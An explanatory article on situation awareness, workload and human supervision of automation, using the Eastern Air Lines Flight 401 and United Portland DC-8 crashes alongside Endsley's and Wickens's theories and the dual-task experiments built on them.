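# Situation awareness, competing mental demands and operator performance under automation

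## What situation awareness, workload and automation mean

Situation awareness is a person's current knowledge of what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what will happen next. The term comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and other equipment. Situation awareness matters a great deal when a person supervises an automated system, such as an autopilot or a car that steers itself, instead of doing the work by hand. That person usually has other tasks too. Pilots also talk to controllers and deal with faults, and drivers follow a route. Two American researchers developed much of the theory about how people perform under these conditions. Mica Endsley modelled how people build up situation awareness with limited attention and memory, and Christopher Wickens worked out which tasks interfere with each other.

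### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner from New York was preparing to land at Miami when the green light that should have confirmed its nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the flight from the flight data and voice recorders. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), the crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed away from the airport to look into the problem.

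At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying by hand, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly and could not get it back in. The captain divided his time between helping him and sending the second officer (the flight engineer) into a bay under the cockpit floor to check the wheel through a sight tube.

At 23:37:24 the aircraft dipped slightly. The NTSB thought it conceivable that the captain had leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilot systems was in use, switched off altitude hold, the function that kept the aircraft at its height. The rest of the autopilot stayed on, but it now held the nose at a steady angle, which light pressure on the wheel would change. The engage lever did not move and no disconnect warning came on. Normally, one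 small light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two panels when altitude hold switched off.

About two minutes later one or both pilots eased the throttles back, and the aircraft began to descend. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signaled that it was 250 feet off the selected altitude. The captain and first officer were discussing how the lens assembly might have been installed incorrectly, and nobody remarked on the chime. At 23:42:05 the first officer said that they had done something to the altitude, and then asked, "We're still at two thousand, right?" The aircraft hit the Everglades seven seconds after his first remark. Of the 176 people on board, 99 died in the crash or soon after, and two more died later of their injuries.

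The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's failure to watch the flight instruments for the last four minutes, because they were preoccupied with the gear light. It found no instrument failure that contributed to the accident. The crew had engaged the autopilot to reduce their workload, and it did free their attention, but they gave all of that attention to the light and did not monitor the autopilot.

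### Perception, comprehension and projection

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley repeats her 1988 definition of situation awareness. It requires a person to perceive the elements of the surroundings "within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehend what they mean (level 2) and project their state in the near future (level 3).

Perception on Flight 401 meant taking in the altimeter reading, the rate of descent, the chime and the light that had gone out, all of which were available in the cockpit. Endsley's list of what a flight crew has to know includes altitude, vertical speed, the modes of the automation and the effect of any degraded system on performance. The autopilot is therefore as much a part of the situation the crew must know about as the ground and the weather are.

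Comprehension is understanding what the readings mean together. The NTSB believed that the pilots pulled the throttles back on purpose, probably because they saw the speed creeping above the 160 to 170 knots they wanted. If so, they read the airspeed correctly but reasoned as if altitude hold were still on, when reducing power would have slowed the aircraft without losing height. Because altitude hold was off, the nose stayed at the same angle and the aircraft descended. The pilots also did not know how little force on the wheel would change the aircraft's attitude in the mode they were in, and they had had little chance to find out because the airline's procedures forbade flying in that mode.

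By projecting the aircraft's descent, the crew would have known how long they had. The air traffic controller came closest to having the information to do this. About half a minute before impact, his radar display showed Flight 401 at 900 feet. He knew that the equipment sometimes displayed wrong altitudes for up to three sweeps, so he thought the figure was probably an error and asked the crew how things were coming along. They answered that they would like to turn back, which reassured him, and he went on with the five other flights in his charge. He had perceived the altitude but misjudged what it meant, so he never worked out where the aircraft would be thirty seconds later.

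The first officer's question about two thousand feet illustrates the difference between situation awareness, which is a state of knowledge, and situation assessment, the process that builds that knowledge and keeps it up to date. Assessment involves attending to information, combining it, comparing it with what one remembers, and projecting what will happen next. The belief that the aircraft was at 2,000 feet had been roughly true at 23:37, but the crew stopped assessing the altitude and kept the belief as the altitude changed. Knowledge of a changing situation can become false without any new mistake by the person who holds it. In Endsley's account, awareness also affects assessment, because what people already know and want directs where they look next, so a crew that believes the autopilot is holding altitude has little reason to check the altimeter.

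The distinction matters when considering mental demands, because it is mainly the assessing that uses attention and working memory (the small store in which people hold and combine information for a few seconds), and other tasks need these too.

### Awareness, decisions and performance

Endsley treats situation awareness, decision making and performance as separate stages, each leading to the next and each with its own influences, such as training, procedures and ability. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorses the concept's usefulness and identifies the distinction between awareness and choice or action as one of the points that need discussion.

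A person can understand a situation and still perform badly because they have no procedure for it, misjudge which risk is worse, or make the right decision too late. The flight recorder on the L-1011 showed the control columns in the nose-up position at impact, so by then somebody had understood enough to pull. People can also choose the right action but fail to carry it out. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes two cars stopped in the left lane of a motorway in Philadelphia in March 2024. One driver swerved around them, and so had presumably seen them and judged correctly what to do, but then lost control and hit the barriers.

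Poor awareness can also end without harm. When Flight 401 first dipped, it lost 100 feet, and about thirty seconds passed before anyone corrected it. The crew's awareness was poor during that time, but the aircraft was high enough to lose the height safely. Because a good result is weak evidence of good awareness, researchers try to measure awareness directly by questioning operators, either while a simulation is frozen (SAGAT) or while the task continues (SPAM).

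Accident statistics need some care for the same reason. In her talk, Endsley cites a 1991 review by Hartel, Smith and Prince of 175 military aviation mishaps, in which situation awareness was the leading causal factor. She also cites her own review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found it to be a major factor in 88% of those associated with human error. These numbers help explain why aviation took the idea seriously. But reviewers know how each flight ended, and they can easily conclude from a crash that someone did not know what was going on. The 88% figure also covers only accidents associated with human error, and has no comparison group of uneventful flights.

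The concept of situation awareness began with fighter pilots. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, write that research in the late 1980s and early 1990s was mostly on fighter aircraft, with some work on other aircraft and outside aviation. The military was interested because pilots want to know where the enemy is and to keep the enemy from knowing where they are. Endsley and Jones warned that more data would not by itself increase awareness. The command centre in the Gulf War of 1991 had equipment for more than 700,000 telephone calls and 152,000 messages a day, and they thought the volume of information by 1997 already exceeded what people could sort through.

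The idea spread from military aviation to air traffic control, driving, and process plants such as refineries and power stations. Some critics prefer to treat awareness as distributed over a whole system of people and displays. Flight 401 gives that view some support, since a screen in Miami showed 900 feet while the pilots believed they were at 2,000. Endsley's reply, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, attributes much of the criticism to misreadings of her model. The individual's knowledge is the natural thing to study when asking what one supervisor can keep up with, because the individual's attention is limited.

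### Mental workload and residual capacity

Mental workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental resources. A resource is a mental capacity that tasks share, so when one task uses more of it, less is left for the others. When total demand is below what the person can supply, the unused part is called residual capacity. A new task can use this capacity without necessarily harming performance on existing tasks. Once it is used up, any further demand takes resources away from those tasks.

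This accounting of mental capacity is useful, but it leaves out where attention goes. Low workload makes good situation awareness possible but does not ensure it. On Flight 401, the weather was clear, the autopilot was on, and three airmen and a maintenance specialist were in the cockpit. The crew probably had enough spare capacity to glance at an altimeter but did not use it to monitor the instruments.

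The San Antonio crash in the NTSB's 2026 report shows the same pattern in a car. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph at night in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system for steering and speed control, when it hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. A camera inside the Ford tracked its driver's eyes. In the last five seconds, as the car covered roughly 550 feet, he looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. His longer glances, of 1 to 1.6 seconds, were at the console where the navigation appeared. He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. Navigation competed with watching the road, even though it is an ordinary part of driving.

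Handing work to a machine does not always lower workload either. Endsley cites a 1985 study by Earl Wiener in which pilots of automated aircraft reported the same or higher workload in the critical phases of flight. She also cites 1994 work by Warm and colleagues in which people who only had to watch for rare events rated their workload as high.

### Degree of automation

Describing an autopilot as on or off can leave out a lot, as Flight 401 shows. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed description. They divided a task into four stages that roughly follow human information processing. At each stage, a machine can have anything from a little to full authority.

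| Stage | Lower level | Higher level | On the L-1011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors collect data and displays present all of it | The system filters out what it ranks as unimportant | Air data computers measure height and speed |
| Analysing information | A display extends a trend into the future | The system merges several readings into one result | The altitude alert compares actual with selected height and sounds a chime |
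| Selecting an action | The system lists options for the person | The system chooses by itself | Altitude hold works out the pitch that will keep the height |
| Carrying out the action | The person does most of the work by hand | The machine does all of it | A servo moves the flight controls |

At the lowest level of automation for selecting actions, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. Higher still, it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person.

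Degree of automation combines how many of the stages the machine covers with how much authority it has in each. When altitude hold disengaged on Flight 401, the autopilot went on selecting and making the movements that kept the nose steady, but no longer made those that maintained altitude. The degree of automation had fallen mid-flight, but the crew were still relying on the higher degree. Some pairs of systems can't be clearly ranked. For example, it isn't obvious whether a diagnostic aid that interprets the state of an entire plant but controls nothing is more or less automated than a simple cruise control.

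Endsley uses a different scale, with ten levels. Each level assigns four roles (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the human, the computer or both. At the level she calls supervisory control, the computer generates options, selects one and implements it, and the human's only role is to share the monitoring.

Both schemes describe the machine more reliably than they predict how its operator will behave. In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what people observe in practice.

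### Monitoring and transparency

Monitoring means checking an automated system's state, actions and outputs to notice when to intervene. When automation does most of a task, monitoring is the part left to the human. A driver using BlueCruise is responsible for detecting hazards on the road and failures of the automation. This requires more than looking at the road. Ford's driver-monitoring system reset its five-second distraction timer after any forward glance of 0.2 seconds, and it classed the driver as attentive in the last seconds before the San Antonio crash.

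Automation transparency means showing the operator what an automated system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. The L-1011 offered little of this. The crew could tell from an unlit light that altitude hold had disengaged, but not why it had or where the aircraft was heading as a result. The two autopilot computers also needed different forces to release altitude hold, so with one of them in use, the first officer's panel might have kept showing "ALT" after the function had stopped. The NTSB believed that the other computer was engaged that night and did not consider the mismatch critical.

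A fuller display might have saved the flight, but only if the crew had given it some of the attention they were giving the gear light. The voice recorder picked up the altitude chime, but the crew did not hear it.

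## How building situation awareness uses attention and working memory

In *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Endsley (1995) traced the steps from a signal, such as a cockpit chime, to knowledge of a situation, and asked where they can fail. She identified limited attention and limited working memory as the main constraints on how much of a situation people can take in and interpret. She also argued that experienced people find ways around both constraints, so the theory's predictions depend heavily on who is doing the task.

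### From the senses to long-term memory

Before a person attends to anything in particular, the senses register simple properties, such as colour, movement, nearness and basic shape, across the whole scene at once. Endsley calls this preattentive processing. It makes some objects stand out, and people tend to attend to those first, but it doesn't tell people what the objects are. A designer's choice of colour or motion therefore affects what an operator perceives. A small steady light going out, which was the L-1011's main sign that altitude hold had disengaged, stands out much less than a light that starts flashing.

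Identifying an object takes focused attention. A pilot has to direct attention to an altimeter to read it, and can do that with only a few instruments at a time, so they read a crowded panel largely by moving from one item to the next. Someone who already knows where a gauge is and what it normally shows can read it faster, though they may also be quicker to see the value they expected.

People hold what they perceive in working memory and combine it there with what they already know. They reach comprehension and projection this way when they have no more efficient method.

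Long-term memory comes last in this sequence but affects all the earlier steps. It contains the categories people use to recognise things, their knowledge of where to look, and what they have learned about causes and effects. Endsley says a striking signal can make people change their goals, and their goals can also lead them to look for particular signals. She thinks competent operators alternate between responding to signals and pursuing goals. They would not finish their tasks if they responded to every signal, but they would miss signs that a goal should be dropped if they only pursued that goal.

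### What assessment and other tasks compete for

Endsley claims that people need attention to perceive and process cues, and also to make decisions and carry out responses. A pilot who is choosing a runway or typing in a route therefore has less attention available for reading instruments. A large volume of information, a hard decision or several simultaneous tasks can exhaust a pilot's attention, and these often occur together in a busy cockpit.

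Endsley claims that when people have no suitable knowledge in long-term memory, they must use working memory to comprehend the situation, project it forward, choose a response and guide their actions, all over the same period. She cites Wickens's 1984 observation that projection is especially demanding because a person has to keep in mind the present state, the future state, the rule that leads from one to the other, and the action that would suit the future state.

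A pilot who wants to know whether the fuel will last through a delay must remember how much there is, know how fast the engines burn it, work out how much will be left afterwards, and have some idea of what to do if that is too little. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to keep all four items in mind until it is finished, because a radio call halfway through may displace one of them. The pilot may then still know the fuel quantity, which is on a gauge, but have no idea how many minutes it will last. On Endsley's account, pressure on working memory should therefore damage comprehension and projection more than perception.

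The claim about attention covers anyone doing work that requires conscious effort, but the claim about working memory applies fully only to people who have to reason the situation out from scratch. Summaries of the theory can easily omit that condition. Endsley drew both claims from existing research on attention and memory. Testing them directly requires dual-task experiments, in which researchers add a second task and measure its effect on awareness.

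### How people get round the limits

The simplest way to cope with limited attention is to look at things in turn, which Endsley calls information sampling. People return most often to sources that matter a lot or change quickly. They rely on long-term memory for those priorities and on working memory to adjust them as events unfold. Air traffic controllers seem to do something similar. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, studied controllers watching traffic they were not controlling and found that as the load rose, the controllers dropped less important information first.

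Sampling leaves gaps, and how much a person misses in a gap depends on how fast the situation is changing. According to the NTSB, Flight 401's initial dip put the aircraft into a descent of 200 feet per minute. A pilot who looked at the altimeter every thirty seconds would have found an error of about 100 feet. At impact the two vertical speed indicators read roughly 3,000 feet per minute. At that rate an aircraft loses 1,500 feet in thirty seconds, which was most of the height Flight 401 started with. People choose how often to look according to how fast they think a value is changing, so they may look too rarely if it is changing faster than they think.

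Goals also save attention by letting people ignore what they don't need, and they determine which knowledge people use to interpret what they see. But people then overlook information relevant to goals they are not currently pursuing. On Flight 401, for example, the approach controller asked for a turn to a heading of 270 degrees at 23:37:48, when altitude hold was apparently already off. To select the heading, the first officer had to attend to the autopilot controls on the glare shield (the ledge above the instrument panel). The altitude hold light was on the same ledge and should have been unlit. Someone raised the nose as the aircraft turned, which halted the descent after 100 feet, so the controller's request may have briefly brought a pilot's eyes back to the instruments. But nobody re-engaged altitude hold. The first officer's goal was to set a heading, and he could do that without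 checking what was controlling the altitude.

Endsley gives most weight to mental models and schemata. A mental model is learned knowledge of how a system works, which lets a person explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. A schema is a learned pattern for a typical situation, such as an aircraft flying level on autopilot. An experienced person needs only a few key cues to match the present situation to a schema, and can then draw comprehension and projection from memory with little reasoning. The schema also supplies likely values for anything the person has not checked. If it comes with a script, a practised sequence of actions, much of the decision is already made. All of this takes much of the work out of working memory.

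The speed of this process also makes it dangerous. A person who matches the situation to the wrong schema still gets a complete and coherent picture, with plausible values filling the gaps, and may explain away the evidence against it. The Miami controller who took a true reading of 900 feet for an equipment error was applying sound general knowledge. Without it he would have spent the night investigating false readings, but in this case it led him to wait when he should have acted.

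With a great deal of practice, people can perceive and respond with little conscious attention, which psychologists call automaticity. This takes the least mental effort, and it works as long as the situation stays the same. But people running on habit are less responsive to new cues, so a driver may go straight past a new stop sign on a road he has driven for years. He may also be unable to say afterwards what he saw on the way. This complicates a theory of awareness, because people can perform well for a while with poor conscious knowledge of what is going on.

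Novices have few of these aids. They do not know which gauges to check often, they have few schemata to match, and actions that an expert performs by habit still take up their attention. They have to do most of their comprehension and projection in working memory while also choosing what to do. Experts lose much of their advantage in a novel situation because they too have to rely more on working memory. They may also be misled by a familiar pattern that almost fits, a problem novices do not face. If Endsley is right, an extra task should hurt a novice more than an expert during routine work, and the difference should shrink when the situation is new to both. A test that uses students on an unfamiliar simulator will tend to find more competition for attention and working memory than the same test with practised operators.

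### Attentional narrowing at Portland and in the Everglades

Stress can also change where attention goes. Endsley uses the term attentional narrowing for the tendency of people under stress, including from a heavy workload, to concentrate on a few sources of information that seem central and neglect the rest. Narrowing can help when the person has picked the right sources. The accidents she cites as examples of narrowing include Flight 401 and the crash of a United Airlines DC-8 that ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978.

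The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) describes the second crash. The landing gear came down with a thump and a jolt, and only the nose gear's green light came on. The crew stayed south and east of the airport at 5,000 feet for about an hour. During that time they ran every check they had for the gear, while the flight attendants prepared the cabin for an emergency landing. Soon after 17:38 the captain told the airline's maintenance centre that he had about 7,000 pounds of fuel and would hold for another 15 or 20 minutes. He gave the senior flight attendant no time limit.

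By about 17:49 the fuel was down to 5,000 pounds, and the feed pump lights were starting to blink, as they should at that quantity. The aircraft had used some 2,000 pounds in about ten minutes, and at that rate it had about 25 minutes of flying left. The captain asked the flight engineer to work out the landing figures for another fifteen minutes in the air, assuming that 3,000 or 4,000 pounds would remain. The flight engineer objected that fifteen minutes would run them low. At the same rate, it would have left about 2,000 pounds. The captain nevertheless had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000.

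The first officer later asked about the fuel again, and the answer was 3,000 pounds. The captain sent the flight engineer to check on the cabin. While he was gone, the captain and first officer discussed the brakes, the evacuation and the time the flight attendants needed. When the flight engineer came back, he warned that they had "about three on the fuel and that's it". The aircraft was then about 5 nautical miles from the airport. The captain answered by telling him to switch off the fuel boost pumps if the gear collapsed on touchdown. The crew kept circling and were about 17 miles out when the flight attendant reported that the cabin was ready. The first engine failed at almost the same moment. The first officer told the captain that they were losing an engine, and the captain asked "Why?" twice before the first officer answered "Fuel." The captain asked for clearance to approach only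 after this exchange. The DC-8 crashed in a suburb about 6 miles short of the airport at around 18:15, killing ten people.

Both crews were preoccupied with landing gear, but their handling of information failed at different points. Nobody on the L-1011 said anything that showed they had noticed the descent until seconds before impact. The DC-8 crew mentioned fuel quantities at least half a dozen times. The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, states that, with one exception, the crew said little during the hold about the fuel on board and what they needed for the approach. The transcript supports the second part of that statement better than the first, because the pilots repeatedly said how much fuel they had but hardly discussed how much they would need to get back or when they would have to leave.

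If attentional narrowing explains Portland, it has to affect how people interpret information as well as where they look. The captain took in the fuel figures but used them for the task that preoccupied him. He treated fuel as a weight in the landing calculation and, in his reply about the boost pumps, as a hazard if the gear collapsed, but not as a limit on how long the aircraft could hold. This fits Endsley's view that active goals determine both what people notice and how they interpret it. *Situation Awareness and Workload in Aviation* separates spatial awareness and awareness of the aircraft's systems from task awareness, which pilots use to decide where to direct their attention and which task comes next. The captain had a fair grasp of the aircraft's position and, until the last few minutes, of how much fuel was left, but he seems to have lost track of which task was urgent.

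This account still involves a good deal of interpretation. The NTSB found that the other two crew members contributed to the accident by failing "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to get their concern across to the captain, but it did not determine which. If the flight engineer understood the danger but expressed it too mildly, the problem was communication or the captain's rank rather than poor awareness.

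In the Everglades case the NTSB also had to consider a physical explanation. The post-mortem found a tumour pressing on the part of the captain's brain that handles vision, and the medical examiner suggested that it could have reduced his peripheral vision. If so, he might have missed the altimeter and vertical speed needles moving while he watched the first officer struggle with the light. His family, friends and fellow pilots had seen no sign of such problems, and the Board concluded that the tumour did not cause the accident. That seems reasonable, particularly since the first officer missed the descent too. But the case shows how little an accident record can reveal about attention, because investigators had to infer it from the crew's words and the movements of the controls.

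### When workload lowers awareness

Endsley argues that situation awareness and workload can vary independently over much of their range, and describes four combinations of the two.

| Awareness | Workload | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The information arrives in a form that takes little effort to use | A pilot in cruise has the route, the traffic and the storms ahead on one clear map |
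| High | High | The person works hard to build a full picture and succeeds | A controller with a dozen aircraft can give the position and next turn of each |
| Low | High | The person tries, but there is too much to take in or combine correctly | The DC-8 crew, with engines failing, disagree about what is in the tanks while they open valves and set up an approach |
| Low | Low | The person is not trying, perhaps from boredom or inattention | A plant operator on a quiet night has not checked a tank level for an hour |

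In Endsley's theory, workload lowers awareness only if a person is trying to maintain awareness and the combined demand of that effort and their other tasks exceeds their capacity. A bored operator isn't trying to maintain awareness, so workload is not the reason his awareness is poor. Taking work away from him might make things worse.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose an operator can supply ten units of effort and uses four to assess the situation, two for decisions and two for the radio, leaving two spare. A new task that needs one unit should not reduce awareness. A new task that needs five brings the total to thirteen, three more than the operator has. The operator may still maintain awareness by dropping the radio and putting off a decision. Awareness falls only if some of the shortfall comes out of assessment. An experiment that adds a small task and finds no change in awareness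 therefore doesn't refute the theory. If an experiment adds a large task and finds no change, the operators may have protected their awareness by neglecting something else.

The Everglades crew probably had capacity to spare, so that crash does not demonstrate overload in this sense. Portland is harder to classify because nobody measured the crew's workload, but for most of that hour the three of them do not seem overloaded, since they were circling in clear weather while others prepared the cabin. Both accidents are better evidence that preoccupation can ruin awareness than that too much work can. The difference matters in practice because removing tasks might have helped an overloaded crew, while a preoccupied one needed something to pull its attention away.

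The condition about capacity also makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can measure an operator's capacity directly. Researchers can explain a drop in awareness by saying that demand exceeded capacity, or steady awareness by saying that it did not, but either explanation is empty without separate evidence of how close the operator was to the limit. They can reduce the problem by increasing the load in steps and predicting in advance where awareness should begin to fail, or by measuring residual capacity separately.

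Another weakness of a single total is that, however well it is measured, it treats five units of listening as equivalent to five units of looking, although a driver can follow a conversation much more easily than he can read a map. To predict which extra task will interfere with assessment, we also need to know what kind of capacity each task uses, which is the subject of Wickens's multiple resource theory.

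## How multiple resource theory predicts which tasks interfere

Multiple resource theory grew out of an earlier idea that all mental work draws on one supply of effort. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed such a model in a 1973 book on attention. In his model, a harder task takes more of this supply, and a second task suffers when too little is left. Many psychologists had previously thought of attention as a single channel that served one task at a time, which made it hard to explain why people often manage two tasks at once with only some loss. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), names Kahneman's book as one of two starting points for his own theory. He adds that the book's last chapter already mentioned "structural interference", meaning interference between tasks that their difficulty could not explain.

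### What a single pool could not explain

In a 1980 chapter, Wickens reviewed more than 50 experiments in which people did two tasks at once, to find what made some pairs easier to combine than others. Tasks were easier to combine when they used different mental structures. Making one task in such a pair harder sometimes did not impair performance on the other, which Wickens called difficulty insensitivity. If both tasks had drawn on a single pool of mental resources, making one harder should have left less for the other.

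A defender of the single pool could reply that the people in those experiments had spare capacity, and that the harder task used only that. Ruling this out requires two results that point in opposite directions. Wickens and Kessel obtained such a pair in a 1979 experiment, which Micalizzi (1981) summarises in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*. People had to detect changes in the behaviour of a system that followed a moving target, either while steering it by hand or while watching an autopilot steer it. Sometimes they also did a second steering task, and sometimes they did mental arithmetic with numbers held in memory.

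The extra steering task disrupted detection only among people who were already steering, while the arithmetic task disrupted it only among people who were watching the autopilot. If all the tasks drew on a single pool of mental resources, whichever extra task took more effort should have disrupted detection more in both conditions. Some of the interference between the two steering tasks may have been physical, since both needed the hands, but that does not explain why arithmetic affected only the people who were watching.

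### The four dimensions

Wickens sorts mental resources along four dimensions, each with two levels. Two tasks interfere less when they fall at different levels.

| Dimension | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action | A pilot can read a gauge while moving a lever more easily than while working out a fuel figure |
| Code | Spatial or verbal | A driver can judge a gap in traffic while talking more easily than while picturing a route |
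| Modality | Seeing or hearing | A pilot can watch the altimeter while listening to a controller more easily than while reading a message |
| Visual channel | Focal or ambient vision | A driver can read a road sign and stay in lane at the same time |

Perception and working memory both belong to the first stage. The distinction between spatial and verbal applies at both stages, so moving a joystick is a spatial response and speaking is a verbal one. Modality matters only for perception, and the distinction between focal and ambient vision applies only to visual perception. People use focal vision to identify detail, such as letters and symbols, mostly at the centre of gaze. They use ambient vision to detect movement and orientation across the whole visual field, which lets a driver glance down at the dashboard and still hold the lane for a moment.

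Using different levels reduces interference but does not remove it. Someone who listens to one thing while looking at another is still perceiving both, and if one is speech and the other is text, both are also verbal.

Wickens chose these dimensions because each roughly matches a division in the brain and corresponds to a choice a designer can make, such as whether to use a keyboard or a voice command. Other researchers have made finer divisions. David Boles and colleagues arrived at 17 resources, 14 of them perceptual, and also found that pairs of tasks interfered more when the resources they used overlapped more. A longer list can describe more patterns of interference, but it is harder to prove wrong than Wickens's short one, because a researcher who finds an unexpected clash can propose another shared resource.

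### Demand, overlap and allocation

The theory has three parts. Demand is how much each task requires, overlap is how far the two tasks require the same resources, and allocation policy is how the person divides resources between them. The simple version of the model that Wickens gives in 2008 turns the first two into a score:

interference = demand of task 1 + demand of task 2 + number of dimensions shared

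Each task gets a demand score of 0 if it is automated, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. "Automated" here means that the person does the task with almost no attention, not that a machine does it. The pair gets one more point for each of the four dimensions on which both tasks use the same level. Adding these points to the two demand scores gives a total from 0 to 8.

Suppose an operator watches a map of moving vehicles (demand 1) while answering messages that take some thought (demand 2). These scores are invented for illustration. The messages could arrive as text on a screen or as speech.

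| | Written messages | Spoken messages |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of the messages | 2 | 2 |
| Demand of the map | 1 | 1 |
| Same stage (perceiving and thinking) | 1 | 1 |
| Same code (the map is spatial, the messages verbal) | 0 | 0 |
| Same modality | 1 | 0 |
| Same visual channel (focal) | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** |

Presenting the messages as speech instead of text lowers the interference score by two points because the operator no longer needs focal vision for both tasks. The messages are just as hard to answer, and the operator still has to think about them and the map at the same time. If the operator were asked where a vehicle was heading, they would have to picture its position, and the score for either format would rise by one point because both tasks would then be spatial.

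Because the parts are added together, two tasks that take no effort but match on every dimension also score 4. But the theory gives no reason to expect much interference between them, since neither task needs the resources they share. A more detailed version of the model avoids this problem by counting a conflict only where both tasks place some demand on those resources.

The score also does not predict how an operator will divide resources between the tasks. An operator with a total of 6 might answer messages late but watch the map well, or answer promptly but miss a vehicle that leaves its route. To predict which task will suffer, a modeller needs to know which one the operator treats as the main task.

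### The driving test

Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (2003), tested the more detailed version with 25 people in a driving simulator. The drivers covered city streets, straight rural roads and curved rural roads while reading back phone numbers of four, seven or ten digits. The numbers appeared just below the horizon or on a screen near the centre console, or came through the loudspeakers, which gave nine combinations of road and display. Horrey and Wickens told the drivers to put controlling the car safely and avoiding hazards first.

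Horrey and Wickens rated each task's demand on eight separate resources, such as focal vision, spatial thinking and speech. They then used a table that gave a conflict value for each pair of resources. Two tasks that both needed focal vision got a conflict of 0.8. Two that both needed the voice got the maximum of 1, because nobody can say two things at once. Even the least similar resources got 0.2, to account for the basic interference from doing two things together. The spoken numbers got a total demand of 6, against 3 for the numbers near the horizon and 4 for those at the console, so the model would favor speech only if its smaller conflict with driving outweighed its greater demand.

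Horrey and Wickens compared the model's scores with how much worse people performed when doing both tasks than when doing one. The model accounted for 98% of the variance in how much slower drivers were to respond to hazards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hazards were rare, so they averaged over the three kinds of road and had only three points to fit. On the usual statistical assumptions, a straight line would fit three points that closely about 9% of the time even if the predictions and results were unrelated.

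The result for reading back phone numbers is better evidence, because it uses all nine combinations. Wickens's 2008 article gives the variance explained as 92%, but the original paper gives 85%. The later figure may be the correlation between prediction and result, since the square root of 0.85 is 0.92. Both figures are high, but the fit depends partly on judgement. Horrey and Wickens acknowledge that setting the demand and conflict values takes expertise, and they probably knew the drivers' results when they set the values, because they had already reported those results in 2002.

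The model explained only 2% of the variance in lane keeping. Horrey and Wickens concluded that drivers protected lane keeping and let their performance on the other tasks suffer instead. Wickens later added that drivers use ambient vision to stay in lane, and that this version of the model lacked separate channels for focal and ambient vision. But the 2003 model did include a simplified form of that distinction, which treated ambient vision as spatial and focal vision as the recognition of objects and symbols, so the omission can explain only part of the poor fit.

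Practice is another possible explanation. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) treats skilled driving as a combination of automatic routines and limited-capacity attention. If experienced drivers hold their lane mainly by routine, lane keeping needs few of the resources that a phone number takes up, and the drivers would not have had to protect it deliberately. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling drivers to prioritize the phone numbers. Lane keeping should then get worse if drivers had been protecting it by giving it priority, but change little if they had been doing it by routine.

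Whatever the reason, the drivers kept their lane but responded more slowly to hazards, although they had been told to protect both. Someone who judged them only by the car's position on the road would have missed the slower responses, which were the more dangerous loss.

### What follows for monitoring

A person monitoring an autopilot or a fleet of vehicles mostly looks, compares and remembers, and only occasionally has to act. In Wickens's terms, monitoring, diagnosing a fault and planning all belong to the stage of perceiving and thinking, while pressing buttons and moving levers belong to the stage of responding. Monitoring should therefore compete more with diagnosis and planning than with manual action.

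Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, conclude from this reasoning that automating control may shift an operator's workload from the resources used to act to those used to perceive and think, rather than lower it. Someone who hands over the steering to work on a problem would then exchange a task that competes little with problem solving for one that competes more.

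Micalizzi tested which mental resources monitoring uses. Eight students watched an autopilot follow a target across a screen and pulled a trigger with the left hand when the system began to respond differently. They also pressed a key with the right hand to show whether a pattern of dots matched one they had memorised. In one version of the dot task, a grid of lines partly obscured the dots, which made them harder to perceive. In another, the students had to press two keys in sequence instead of one, which made the response harder.

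The reasoning depends on how the difficulties combine. If monitoring and seeing the dots use the same resources, the grid should slow people more when they are also monitoring. If monitoring and pressing keys use different resources, the second key press should slow them by the same amount with or without monitoring. Averaged over two speeds of disturbance to the autopilot, the results were roughly these:

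| | Extra time caused by the grid | Extra time caused by the second key press |
|---|---|---|
| Dot task alone | 71 milliseconds | 60 milliseconds |
| Dot task while monitoring | 128 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |

The grid added nearly twice as much time when people were monitoring, as the theory predicts. The second key press added less time when they were monitoring, which the theory does not predict. Micalizzi suggests that people may have mobilised more capacity for responding when they were busier. The students detected failures about as quickly with the dot task as without it, so they had not answered faster on one task by neglecting the other.

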